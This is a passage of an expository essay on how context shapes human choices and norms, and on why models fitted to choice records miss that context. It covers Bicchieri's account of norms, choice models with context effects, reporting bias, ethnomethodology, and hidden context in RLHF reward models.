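The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how people move between conventions in the 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. In outline, the account runs as follows:

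1. Someone notices cues, such as the place, the words people use or who is present, and recognises a familiar kind of situation, such as a business deal or a favour between friends.
2. Recognising the situation brings to mind a rule for how people behave in it.
3. The person has some belief about whether enough other people follow the rule in such situations, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. They also have a belief about whether enough people think they ought to follow it, and might punish them if they don't. This is a normative expectation.
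4. If both expectations are in place, the person prefers to follow the rule, even at some cost. If either is missing, they may do whatever they would otherwise have done.

The preference for following the rule is thus conditional. Someone who refuses to steal on principle will refuse even if everyone else steals, but someone who queues because of a norm may stop once others push ahead. Krupka and Weber's formula lacks this condition because it gives each inappropriate act the same penalty regardless of how many other people commit it.

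Cues can change behaviour abruptly because they can replace one rule with another. Leaving $20 on the table is polite in a restaurant but rude after dinner at a friend's house. As the dinner becomes more like a restaurant meal, the guest at some point decides that it is a different kind of occasion, so the right tip jumps from zero instead of rising smoothly.

A small change in expectations can have the same effect. In the invented prisoner's dilemma, suppose that betraying someone who cooperates feels as bad to a player as losing $4, while defecting against a defector doesn't bother them. If the player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p and defecting is worth (6 – 4) × p + 1 × (1 – p) = p + 1, so cooperating is better when p is above one third. A player whose estimate rises from 30% to 40% will therefore switch from defecting to cooperating, although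 neither the payoffs nor the player's values have changed.

In a group of such players, expectations can confirm themselves. If everyone expects 40% cooperation, everyone cooperates, which gives them reason to cooperate again next time, but if everyone expects 30%, nobody cooperates. A name that raised expectations from 30% to 40% could therefore switch the whole group from defection to cooperation. An observer who had only seen the group while expectations were between 0% and 30% would have seen only defection and had no sign of the threshold. Real players have different expectations and feel differently about betrayal, so they switch at different points and the group average changes more gradually.

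The experiments fit this account reasonably well, but they don't show that every cue brings a norm to mind. In a dictator game, nobody has to guess what a partner will do. *Investigating Dishonesty* reports that Anna Dreber and colleagues found no effect of changing the wording of such games, but another team found one when it described the game in terms of taxes to bring out Americans' political identities. So a new name alone doesn't reliably change what dictators do. Letting them take money or having everyone earn it changed their choices much more, perhaps because those changes alter what keeping the money means.

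### How much conventions vary

In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 90 societies largely agreed on which of 150 combinations of behaviour and situation were more acceptable than others. This suggests that many everyday conventions follow a pattern, so people's behaviour in one situation may help predict their behaviour in another.

Some participants also said why someone might disapprove of each act. They tended to call kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless. The act itself accounted for 91% of the variation in how vulgar behavior seemed, but only 40% of the variation in how inconsiderate it seemed and 21% in how senseless, so those two objections depended heavily on where the act took place. How inconsiderate and senseless an act seemed in a particular place accounted for about 89% of the differences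 in its acceptability from one situation to another.

The smaller differences between societies also partly followed a pattern. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity had more permissive norms overall, but were stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Someone who moves abroad can therefore rely on much of what they already know about how to behave.

Eriksson and colleagues compared their survey with one that Michele Gelfand and colleagues had run twenty years earlier. The two surveys shared 12 behaviours, all 10 situations and 26 societies, though the detailed comparison covers 22 of those societies. Norms became slightly more permissive overall, by an estimated 0.03 points on a six-step scale, but that average combines larger changes in opposite directions. Acceptability rose by 0.48 points for listening to music on headphones and 0.28 for eating, while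 it fell by 0.31 for arguing and 0.19 for laughing out loud. Headphones became more acceptable in 21 of the 22 societies, and arguing in only three.

Eriksson and colleagues expected people to become more relaxed about vulgar behaviour, because more individualistic societies are more relaxed about it. Instead, people became stricter. So the pattern across societies at one time didn't correctly predict how norms would change over the next twenty years. With only two surveys, nobody can tell whether the changes were gradual or sudden. In the newer survey, most participants whose status was known were students.

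### Why conventions are hard to observe

Eriksson and colleagues could measure these conventions because they knew which behaviours to ask about. A newcomer to a group doesn't know what to ask, and people seldom state a rule that everyone already follows. If nobody in an office eats before noon, there may be a rule against it, or nobody may be hungry. As long as everyone waits until noon, an observer never sees what would happen to someone who ate earlier.

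Even seeing someone punished may not reveal which rule they broke. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can learn a group's norms, points out that people often punish violations with silence, avoidance or exclusion, without explaining what the offender did wrong. Suppose a newcomer does five things differently from everyone else at a meeting and the room goes quiet. Any one of the five, or any combination, could be the reason, which makes 2⁵ – 1 = 31 possibilities. The silence might also have nothing to do with the newcomer, for example if everyone is tired. The newcomer could narrow down the possibilities by changing one thing at a time, but would risk offending people again at each meeting.

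Thinking about what would be good for the group doesn't always help predict what people do either. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described what they called silly rules, which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Dress codes and greeting rituals are common examples. Groups can enforce such rules as seriously as important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules give members an easy and frequent way to check whether the group enforces its rules at all. Members may rarely see how their group responds to theft, but they can see every day how it responds to the wrong clothes.

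A silly rule can serve this purpose whatever it requires, so two similar groups can settle on opposite rules. Wynn and colleagues add that norms can emerge or change within a single episode of repeated interaction. That is far faster than the changes in Eriksson and colleagues' survey, which took place over twenty years. The survey used behaviours that make sense almost everywhere, and a few common objections explained most of the ratings. Those objections are much less useful for predicting whether a particular office expects people to wear a tie or shake hands. A newcomer can learn that only by asking or by watching people there.

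## How can a model represent context, and how much data does that take?

In the simplest choice model, an option keeps the same value whatever else is on offer. The most direct repair is to let its value depend on the whole choice set, C:

P(i | C) = exp(u(i | C)) / sum of exp(u(j | C))

This is the earlier formula with the fixed value v_i replaced by u(i | C), the value of option i when the choice set is C. Economists call this the universal logit model. Because a modeller can pick new values for every menu, the model can fit any pattern of choices but can't predict choices from a new menu. Even if we know the values of flats A and B when only those two are listed, their values could be anything once the agent lists D. A useful model needs a rule that links choices in one menu or situation to choices in another.

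### Attention that moves between attributes

One way to find such a rule is to describe how a person reaches a decision. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend did this in 1993 with decision field theory, and in 2001 they and Robert Roe extended it to choices among three or more options. Applied to the flats from the decoy example, the theory works like this:

1. The tenant attends to one attribute at a time, such as the rent, and their attention moves between attributes at random.
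2. At each moment, every flat has a score, which is how good it is on that attribute compared with the other flats.
3. The tenant's preference for each flat builds up from these scores. Meanwhile the flats suppress one another, and similar flats do so more strongly.
4. The tenant takes the first flat whose preference reaches a threshold.

The third step has a formula:

new preference for i = s × (old preference for i) – sum of c_ij × (old preference for j) + score of i

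The number s controls how quickly old impressions fade, and c_ij is the strength of the suppression between flats i and j.

Flat D is worse than A on both rent and commute, so the preference for D tends to fall below zero. Suppose it reaches –2. Because D is similar to A, c_AD might be 0.05, and the suppression term then adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to A's preference at each step. B is very different from D, so c_BD is close to zero and the term adds almost nothing to B's preference. A worse option therefore raises the preference for a similar but better one, which is the attraction effect.

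The similarity effect comes from shifts in attention, much as in elimination by aspects. Both buses become more attractive when a traveller thinks about parking, so they split the choices made at those moments. The compromise effect, like the attraction effect, depends on suppression. The theory can produce all three effects with the same parameters.

Suppression takes time to build up, so the theory predicts larger attraction and compromise effects when people deliberate longer. Experiments have found this, as well as smaller effects under time pressure. This is evidence against the idea that decoys work by offering people a quick shortcut, since people in a hurry should then rely more on that shortcut.

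The theory needs a number for each option on each attribute, which is easy to supply for rents but hard for photos of hotel rooms. It also doesn't include who the person is with or where they are, unless the modeller works out how these change the threshold or the attention paid to each attribute.

### A number for each pair of options

A modeller can also ignore the mental process and estimate directly how options affect each other. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a model in which

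P(i | C) is proportional to exp(sum of u_ij over the other options j in C)

The number u_ij is how much the presence of j raises or lowers the value of i. We divide each option's result by the total for the menu to get its probability.

In the flats example, tenants split evenly between A and B, so u_AB equals u_BA and we can set both to zero. When the agent adds D, the shares become 60%, 38% and 2%. The odds between A and B are now exp(u_AD – u_BD), so

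u_AD – u_BD = ln(60/38), or about 0.46

A positive difference means D helps A more than it helps B. If we set u_BD to zero, u_DA + u_DB must be about –2.94 to match D's small share.

The model now fits both menus exactly, however we split –2.94 between u_DA and u_DB. If all of it goes to u_DA, the model predicts that half of tenants would choose D over B when those are the only two flats, but only 5% would if all of it goes to u_DB. We can't tell which split is right from the existing records, but we could find out by offering tenants just B and D.

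Seshadri and colleagues prove that no amount of data solves this problem if every menu has the same number of options. Choices from all menus of two different sizes are enough to solve it, provided that at least one of those sizes is neither two options nor the full list.

Fitting the choices among three flats is a weak test of the pairwise model, because with three options it can match any set of shares. Its main assumption, that the effects of different options add up, only matters with four or more. Suppose the agent lists a second decoy, E, that favours A as much as D does. The model predicts that the odds of A to B will rise from 1.58 to 1.58 × 1.58, or about 2.5. The actual rise may be smaller, because a tenant who has already noticed that A beats D may not care that A also beats E.

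### Counting the numbers

How much data a model needs depends largely on how many free parameters it has. The table shows the count for 20 options, first in a single situation and then across 1,024 situations that each have their own parameters. Ten yes/no features, such as whether it is a weekend or whether the boss is present, define those 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations.

| Assumption | One situation | 1,024 situations |
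|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 19 | 19,456 |
| Pairwise effects | 379 | 388,096 |
| Every choice set free | 9,437,185 | about 9.7 billion |

Of the 20 fixed values, 19 are free, because only the differences between them matter. Likewise, 379 of the 20 × 19 = 380 pairwise effects are free, because adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing.

Twenty options can form 1,048,555 menus of two or more. Recording 100 choices from each menu would take 105 million choices and give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for an option chosen half the time. Doing the same in all 1,024 situations would take 107 billion choices. By comparison, one of the larger public datasets, which covers hotel bookings on Expedia, has 275,609 transactions.

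Real choices also tend to involve the same sets of options again and again. A canteen serves the same few menus every week, and some combinations of features almost never occur, so most cells in the full table stay empty even when the dataset is large. In one of the datasets that Seshadri and colleagues used, people saw three nature photos at a time and picked the odd one out. The 120 photos can form 280,840 sets of three, but the data contain only 3,355 of them, or about 1.2%. Even the pairwise model has over 14,000 numbers to estimate, roughly four for every set in the data.

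A model can fill the empty cells only by assuming they resemble the ones with data in some way. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is one such assumption, and a weaker one is that pairwise effects add up.

A model can also assume that a few hidden characteristics explain how options affect each other. Seshadri and colleagues give each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it influences them. Multiplying one option's response list by another's influence list, entry by entry, and adding the results gives u_ij. If each list has two numbers, 20 options need 80 numbers instead of 380, and the model can estimate how two options affect each other even if they have never been on the same menu. On the photos, this version predicted choices in held-out data much better than the full pairwise model did. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context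 Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) links context effects to the options' features, so a modeller can use the effect of one expensive option to predict the effect of another that nobody has offered yet.

An overly flexible model can also lead researchers to find context effects that aren't there. Seshadri and colleagues simulated choices among six options that obeyed independence, then tested for violations. Comparing the fixed-value model with the pairwise model produced false positives about 5% of the time, the intended rate. Comparing the fixed-value model with the universal logit model produced far more, unless the dataset was very large.

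### How complicated are the effects in real choices?

Pairwise effects may not be enough, because an option might gain value only when two particular others are present, as when a camera becomes the middle one of three. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write an option's value as its own fixed value, plus an effect for each other option, each pair of other options, and so on for larger groups. Their neural network lets the modeller set the maximum group size.

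The network first turns each option's features, such as price, into a list of numbers. Each layer then averages the lists of all the options on the menu and uses the average to adjust each option's list. After one layer, an option's list reflects the separate effect of each other option. The second layer averages these adjusted lists, so a two-layer network can also represent the joint effect of two other options, but not of three.

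Zhang and colleagues compared models on bookings from one hotel and on two surveys of travel around San Francisco. The table converts their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option the person chose, in data not used to train it.

| Data | Fixed values | Pairwise effects | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
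| Commutes | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

In all three datasets, most of the improvement came from pairwise effects. On the shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo limited to the joint effects of at most two other options fitted the training data almost exactly as well as one with no limit. If this is typical, modellers can ignore most of the 9.4 million numbers. But these menus had at most 11 options. A person's travel options also partly depend on who they are. Someone without a car can't drive to work alone, so the menu gives the model information about the traveller, and some of the apparent context effects may really be differences between people.

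The menu seems to matter less when a model has more information about each option. In a London survey of 81,086 trips, the simplest choice model assigned a typical probability of 42% to the option the traveler chose. A neural network that used features such as cost, travel time and age more flexibly, but valued each option separately, reached 51%. DeepHalo, which also let the options affect each other, reached 53%.

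### When the situation sets the weights

These models deal mainly with the menu. To include the wider situation without estimating separate numbers for 1,024 versions of it, a modeller needs some idea of which situations people treat alike. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, propose that people first work out what kind of problem they face by comparing it with problems they have solved before, and that the kind of problem they recognise then determines what they pay attention to.

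Their main example is a jar of jam. In a plain jar on a supermarket shelf, it reminds people of buying groceries, so they focus on the price. In a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, the same jam reminds them of enjoying breakfast at home, so they focus on the quality. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, write the jam's value in this theory as

u = a_Q × quality – a_P × price

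where a_Q and a_P are the weights that the person gives to quality and price.

Suppose the jam's quality is worth 6 to a shopper, its price counts 5 against it, and context changes only the weights on these two values. If the shopper sees the choice as buying, the weights might be 0.5 for quality and 1 for price, which gives 3 – 5 = –2, and they leave the jam on the shelf. If they see it as consuming, the weights might be 1 and 0.5, which gives 6 – 2.5 = 3.5, and they buy it.

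Because the shopper settles on one type of problem, a small change in the situation can change the choice abruptly. Bordalo and colleagues put situations on a scale from 0, typical of buying, to 1, typical of consuming. In their worked example, someone who has had both experiences equally often switches from treating the situation as buying to treating it as consuming at 0.5. Someone with 10% more experience of buying switches at 0.85, and someone with over 15% more never switches. Experience has such a strong effect because people ignore features of the situation that don't fit the type of problem they know best. The exact figures depend on formulas chosen for convenience, but the theory explains how two people with the same tastes and income could react differently to the same shop.

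This could greatly reduce the data needed. If the ten yes/no features matter only through their effect on this scale, a modeller needs roughly one number for each feature instead of separate numbers for every combination. But the modeller has to know which types of problem people have in mind. Bordalo and colleagues take the types as given and use just two for consumer choice. Listing the types that people recognise at work or among friends would be much harder.

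Earlier experiments by Bordalo, John Conlon and others give some evidence for the switching. People had to combine how common something was with how reliable a piece of evidence was. They tended to use one number and neglect the other, so their answers formed two separate clusters. Many switched from one number to the other when the same statistics came in a story about taxis instead of a problem about balls in urns. A model that gives both numbers stable weights and adds some random error would not produce the two clusters.

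A shift towards the fancy jam is weaker evidence, because the shop might make anything fancy more appealing by a fixed amount without changing the weights. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the price and quality in each situation and see whether people become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues did this with large language models. In all 12 models, cues about pleasure led to more choices of the premium product than cues about practicality did. But among the 10 models whose sensitivity they could measure, both weights moved in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. A model can therefore reproduce the shift in people's choices without weighing price and quality the way the theory says people do.

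### Learning context effects from thousands of problems

Researchers can collect enough data for a network to find a rule, instead of choosing one in advance. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k, a collection of 242,879 choices between pairs of gambles in 13,006 problems. On average, 16 people answered each problem. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson and others, 2021) then compared theories using the same data.

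Their starting point was prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It values a gamble as

V = sum of π(p) × v(x)

where each outcome has a payoff x and a probability p. The function v usually makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, and π gives extra weight to small probabilities. If losses count double, a coin toss to win or lose $100 is worth 0.5 × 100 – 0.5 × 200 = –50, so people turn it down.

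Reichman and colleagues explain that Peterson and colleagues built several psychological theories into neural networks as constraints. A tightly constrained network had to use the same v and π for every problem, while an unconstrained one could learn any relationship between the numbers on the screen and people's choices. If a constrained network predicts as well as the unconstrained one, its assumptions probably leave out little that matters for prediction.

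Making v and π depend on the context was enough to match the unconstrained network. In a version called a mixture of theories, a small network takes both gambles as input and sets the blend of several candidates for v and several for π for each problem. The value of one gamble can therefore depend on the other. For example, losses might count twice as much as gains in one problem and hardly more than gains in another, where the coin toss would be worth close to zero.

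So the theory's basic form can be kept if its parameters vary with the problem. This doesn't prove that people blend theories in their heads, since another model might predict equally well. The context here is also narrow, because it consists only of the numbers that describe the problem, and everyone chose in the same online experiment.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in games, reported in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They had 4,900 people play 2,416 two-player games with two options per player, and recorded 93,460 decisions. Here the context was the table of payoffs. They scored each model from 0%, for predictions no better than random, to 100%, for predictions as good as an unconstrained neural network's.

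Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best response to the other's strategy, scored 22%. A behavioural model which assumes that players reason to a limited depth, make random errors and dislike risk scored 82% with the same parameters in every game. Letting a network adjust the depth of reasoning and two error parameters to each game raised the score to 97%.

Most of this improvement didn't require changing how many steps ahead the players reasoned, since a version that fixed this at two steps still scored 96%. What mattered more was how consistently people chose the better option. In the model,

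P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(–η × (value of A – value of B)))

where a larger η means fewer errors. If A is worth 2 more than B, a player chooses A 88% of the time when η is 1, but only 60% of the time when η is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues found that η was lower in games that were harder to work out. They built an index of complexity from features of the games, and in a second experiment people took longer over games that scored higher on it and felt less certain of their choices. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. Context can therefore change how random people's choices are, as well as which option they prefer.

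### Getting by with less data

Few areas of life have a dataset like choices13k. Reichman and colleagues point out that simple models usually predict better than flexible ones when data are scarce, and worse when data are plentiful. Bourgin and colleagues got some of the benefits of both by training a network on the predictions of a psychological theory before training it on human choices.

The BEAST theory estimates each gamble's average payoff and then adjusts for four tendencies, including expecting the worst and treating all outcomes as equally likely. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new gambling problems, used BEAST to predict how people would choose in each, and trained a network to reproduce the predictions. They then trained the network further on real choices, changing it only slightly at each step so that it kept most of what it had learned.

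In a 2015 prediction competition with only 90 problems, 30 of them for testing, an ordinary network trained on the raw numbers had a typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) of 27 percentage points. BEAST's error was 10 points, and the pretrained network's was 7. On choices13k, pretraining reduced the error from 20 points to 13 when the network learned from about 100 problems with human data. With all of the roughly 10,400 training problems, the error was 9.7 points with or without pretraining.

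Pretraining therefore replaces data with assumptions. BEAST supplies plausible guesses where human data is missing, which help a lot when there are few human choices to train on but hardly at all when there are thousands. If people in a new setting don't share the tendencies that BEAST describes, the network starts with wrong predictions and needs real choices to correct them. Pretraining also requires a reasonably good theory, and researchers have studied gambles far more than most other decisions.

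Researchers can also make each new observation more informative. In active learning, they use the model's predictions to choose the next question. If the model already predicts that 95% of people will prefer one gamble to another, asking about that pair adds little information, so researchers ask about pairs where it predicts an even split. Reichman and colleagues warn that this can produce a skewed collection of problems, which may be a poor test for later models. Active learning also works only when researchers can create the situation they want to ask about, which is easy with gambles but not with recessions.

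## Why do records of past choices leave out the context that shaped them?

Researchers can't create a recession to study how people behave in one, so they have to learn from records of what people did in past recessions. Someone else usually kept those records for another purpose, such as billing, and left out much of what influenced people's choices.

Suppose diners at a restaurant tip 90% of the time when they eat in company and 30% of the time when they eat alone. The till records the bill and the tip, but not whether anyone else was at the table. Last year 70% of meals were in company, so the share of meals with a tip was

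0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%

A model fitted to these records gives every meal a 72% chance of a tip. This year the restaurant adds a lunch counter, and only 20% of meals are eaten in company. Diners still tip at 90% of those meals and 30% of the rest, so the true rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, and the model's forecast is 30 points too high.

Diners respond to company exactly as they did before. If the till had recorded whether diners had company, the modeller would see a covariate shift, with more solo meals and the same response to each kind of meal. Because it didn't, all meals look alike in the data, and the overall response has fallen from 72% to 42%. The modeller sees this as a conditional shift, and the owner may conclude that customers have become less generous.

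More data of the same kind doesn't help. The 72% has a margin of error of about 3 points with a thousand of last year's meals and about 0.1 points with a million, but this year's forecast is off by 30 points either way. Testing the model on held-out meals from last year wouldn't reveal the problem, because 70% of those were in company too. Recording company for 100 meals eaten with others and 100 eaten alone would be enough to estimate the two rates to within about 6 and 9 points, and those estimates would still be right this year.

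Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, measured how much recorded context helps a model predict people's choices. People had seen a central image surrounded by others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned these answers into odd-one-out problems. In one, the three images are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When the central image was a deer, people left out the canoe, presumably because the other two pictures contain animals. A model that ignored the central image left out the dog, the only picture without a vehicle. When the model used the central image to adjust how it compared the other three, its accuracy improved by up to 15%, with some improvement for all six image networks tested. The researchers could make this adjustment only because the people who collected the data had recorded which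 image was in the centre.

### What records leave out

Companies often log what people chose but not what else they could have chosen. In the earlier drinks example, 73% of people took tea over coffee, which implied that tea's value was 1 higher. Suppose the canteen has no tea for a fifth of its customers, who all take coffee instead. Tea's share of sales falls to 58%, and a modeller who has only the till records will estimate the difference in value at 0.34. The estimate falls even though people like tea as much as before, because the records don't show whether customers who took coffee could have had tea.

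People who decide not to act may leave no record. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) describes a teenager who drafts a post about a bad day, worries that friends will share it too widely, and deletes it. Another teenager never thinks of posting. A record of posts wouldn't distinguish the two. Even when people do act, they may do the same thing for different reasons. A junior employee may vote for a strategy because dissent seems dangerous, while a senior colleague votes for it because it seems right. A secret ballot would probably change only the junior employee's vote, but a modeller couldn't predict that from a record of open votes.

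Some of the missing context is private information. The best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Modellers leave such facts out because each one is rare. If a broken leg keeps a professor at home on one evening in a thousand, adding it to the formula would hardly improve the average prediction. But a hundred different mishaps, each equally rare, could account for nearly all of the 10% of evenings when the formula is wrong.

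Meehl's example doesn't mean people should overrule formulas whenever they have extra information. In the same book, Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons and found that formulas nearly always predicted at least as well as trained clinicians. A broken leg is unusual because its effect is obvious. Most private information is harder to interpret, and someone looking for reasons to overrule a formula will probably find too many.

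### Writers leave out the obvious

Large language models learn mostly from text, and people choose what to write about. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 0.7 million times and "blinked" 0.4 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and "won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

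Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme trace it partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. They also write about what interests them, so they rarely mention unusual but trivial facts either, such as a scratch on someone's arm.

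Conventions are hard to learn from text because people who follow them have little to report. Suppose 95% of diners in a town tip. People write about one in 10,000 meals with a tip but one in 100 meals without one, because a missing tip makes a better story. Then 84% of the written reports are about diners who didn't tip, and a system that treated the reports as a fair sample would estimate that only 16% of diners tip.

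But people's phrasing also reveals what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Similarly, an angry post about a missing tip is evidence that people in the town expect one. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for such constructions instead of only counting reports, though they don't think this solves the whole problem.

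Large language models seem to pick up some of this indirect evidence. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models exaggerated reporting bias, but in this test very large models could overcome it. However, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias still makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Colours are also an easier case than conventions, because an object's typical colour doesn't depend on who is present.

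### Could anyone list the relevant context in advance?

So far, the remedy has been to record more of the context, such as who was present, what was in stock and what people nearly did. Some sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that no such list could be complete, because people create the context as they act.

Part of the argument comes from an exercise in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down an ordinary conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. In one conversation, a husband tells his wife that their four-year-old son put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted up. She asks whether he took the boy to the record store. Her question makes sense only because she has worked out from the meter that they parked somewhere, and she knows that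 her husband stopped at the record store that day.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman discusses the exercise in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a report that became a book in 1987. As Garfinkel kept demanding more precision in the right-hand column, the students gave up and said the task was impossible. Suchman argues that each clarification they wrote created something else to clarify, so they weren't copying out a fixed stock of shared knowledge.

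Suchman makes the same point about buying bread. The philosopher Margaret Boden had listed what a shopper needs to know, including which bakers are open, how to get there, how to speak to a shopkeeper and how to handle money. Anyone could extend the list, and Suchman sees no rule for deciding where to stop. A person hurrying out of an office may never have considered whether the floor continues beyond the door, but if asked, will say they believed it did. According to Suchman, we create such background assumptions when we explain an action, so the person may have had no such assumption to record beforehand.

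People also resist spelling these things out. Garfinkel had 23 students ask acquaintances to clarify ordinary remarks. A woman who mentioned having a flat tyre became hostile when a student asked what she meant. A man who had asked a student "How are you?" lost his temper when the student asked whether he meant health, money or peace of mind. Conversations contain little explicit context partly because people expect others not to need it.

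The computer scientist Paul Dourish applied these ideas to devices that respond to their surroundings. Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, found that designers of such devices usually make four assumptions:

- Context is information, which a system can store like any other information.
- Designers can decide in advance what counts as context for an activity.
- What counts as context stays the same each time people do the activity.
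- Context is separate from the activity that takes place in it.

Dourish rejects all four. When two friends chat in a café, the café may be just background until one of them says it is too public and they should go elsewhere. The café then becomes the subject of the conversation. In this view, context is something people do together, and whether a feature is relevant depends on how the interaction goes.

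The tipping example has the same difficulty. Suppose a diner eating alone notices a colleague at the next table. If the colleague waves and they start talking, the diner is in company. If they both pretend not to have noticed, the diner is probably still alone, or perhaps in a new and slightly awkward situation the data has no column for. The correct entry in the "company" column depends on what the two of them do, so nobody could have filled it in when the diner sat down.

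The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a related objection to early AI programs. Some of these stored knowledge in frames, which are ready-made descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party or a restaurant meal. A frame specifies which facts matter, but the program first has to recognise which situation it is in. Dreyfus argued that this would take another frame, and choosing that frame would take another, without end. Philosophers discuss this regress as part of the frame problem, which *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines as explaining how a system can act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

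### A forecaster needs less than a full description

Predicting a choice doesn't require a complete account of its context, only the features that help predict it. Nobody could finish writing down everything the wife in Garfinkel's example understood, but a forecaster might predict well whether the family would shop again on Saturday from their past shopping days. A short list can also explain much about conventions, as Eriksson and colleagues' survey suggests, since a few common objections were behind most of its ratings.

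The restaurant example can test this reply. Suppose the till doesn't record whether diners eat in company, but the modeller notices that large bills predict tips. Four-fifths of meals in company have a large bill, compared with a tenth of solo meals. From last year's data, the model learns that diners tip on 87% of large bills and 50% of small ones, which is much better than predicting 72% for everyone. But when only 20% of meals are in company, diners tip on 70% of large bills and 33% of small ones. The model then predicts tips at 59% of meals, when diners actually tip at 42%.

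The size of the bill therefore removes slightly less than half of the error. It predicts tips only because it is related to company, and that relation changes with the mix of diners. So the reply is right about any feature that people respond to, as long as they keep responding to it in the same way. It is only partly right about a feature that stands in for something unrecorded, and the modeller can't tell from a good score on past data which kind of feature they have. Dourish's objection to assuming that context is stable still holds in this weaker form. The stronger conclusion, that nobody can usefully represent context, doesn't follow just because nobody can describe it completely.

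The reply also works better for prediction than for explanation. Kim and Boggust accept that when researchers simulate people with language models only to predict behaviour, matching that behaviour is enough. But researchers who want to know why teenagers stay silent, or what would change that, also need the teenagers' reasons. Kim and Boggust therefore propose storing each situation together with the person's reasoning and the resulting action. However, people have only partial access to their own reasons and tend to report the respectable ones, and the paper leaves open how to check a simulation's reasoning against a real person's.

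Large language models avoid one of the problems that Dourish and Dreyfus identified, because they accept context as free text. Nobody has to design the columns in advance, and a user can add that a colleague waved from the next table. Dreyfus's regress also seems less of a problem for a network that doesn't look up a frame by following explicit rules. But somebody still has to notice the wave and think it worth mentioning. People describing a situation leave out what they take for granted, and although language models can fill in some unstated details, they can't recover a fact that nothing in the description hints at. Nor can free text add the missing context to last year's till records, unless someone wrote down what happened at each table.

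### Hidden context in the training of chatbots

The same arithmetic applies when developers use people's choices to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model usually has the same form as the simplest choice model, with scores in place of values.

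The reward model receives the prompt and the answers, but usually no information about who the rater was or what the rater was thinking about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse how such hidden context affects raters' choices in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their definition of hidden context covers differences in raters' tastes and instructions, influences such as the day of the week, and errors of judgment.

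Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B, and each rater always picks the answer they prefer.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 60% of raters | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit to the other 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average benefit | 0.6 | 4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

The reward model scores A ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than B, so the language model learns to favour A. But B's average benefit is more than six times as large as A's. The picks record which answer each rater preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them.

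Collecting more picks wouldn't help. If the 40% had preferred B by only 1 to 0, every pick would have been the same, but A would have had the higher average benefit, at 0.6 against 0.4. No method can distinguish these two cases using only the picks. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no procedure can always rank answers by average benefit using only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the few who need them.

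What the reward model does follow is the Borda count, which takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a picked over b)

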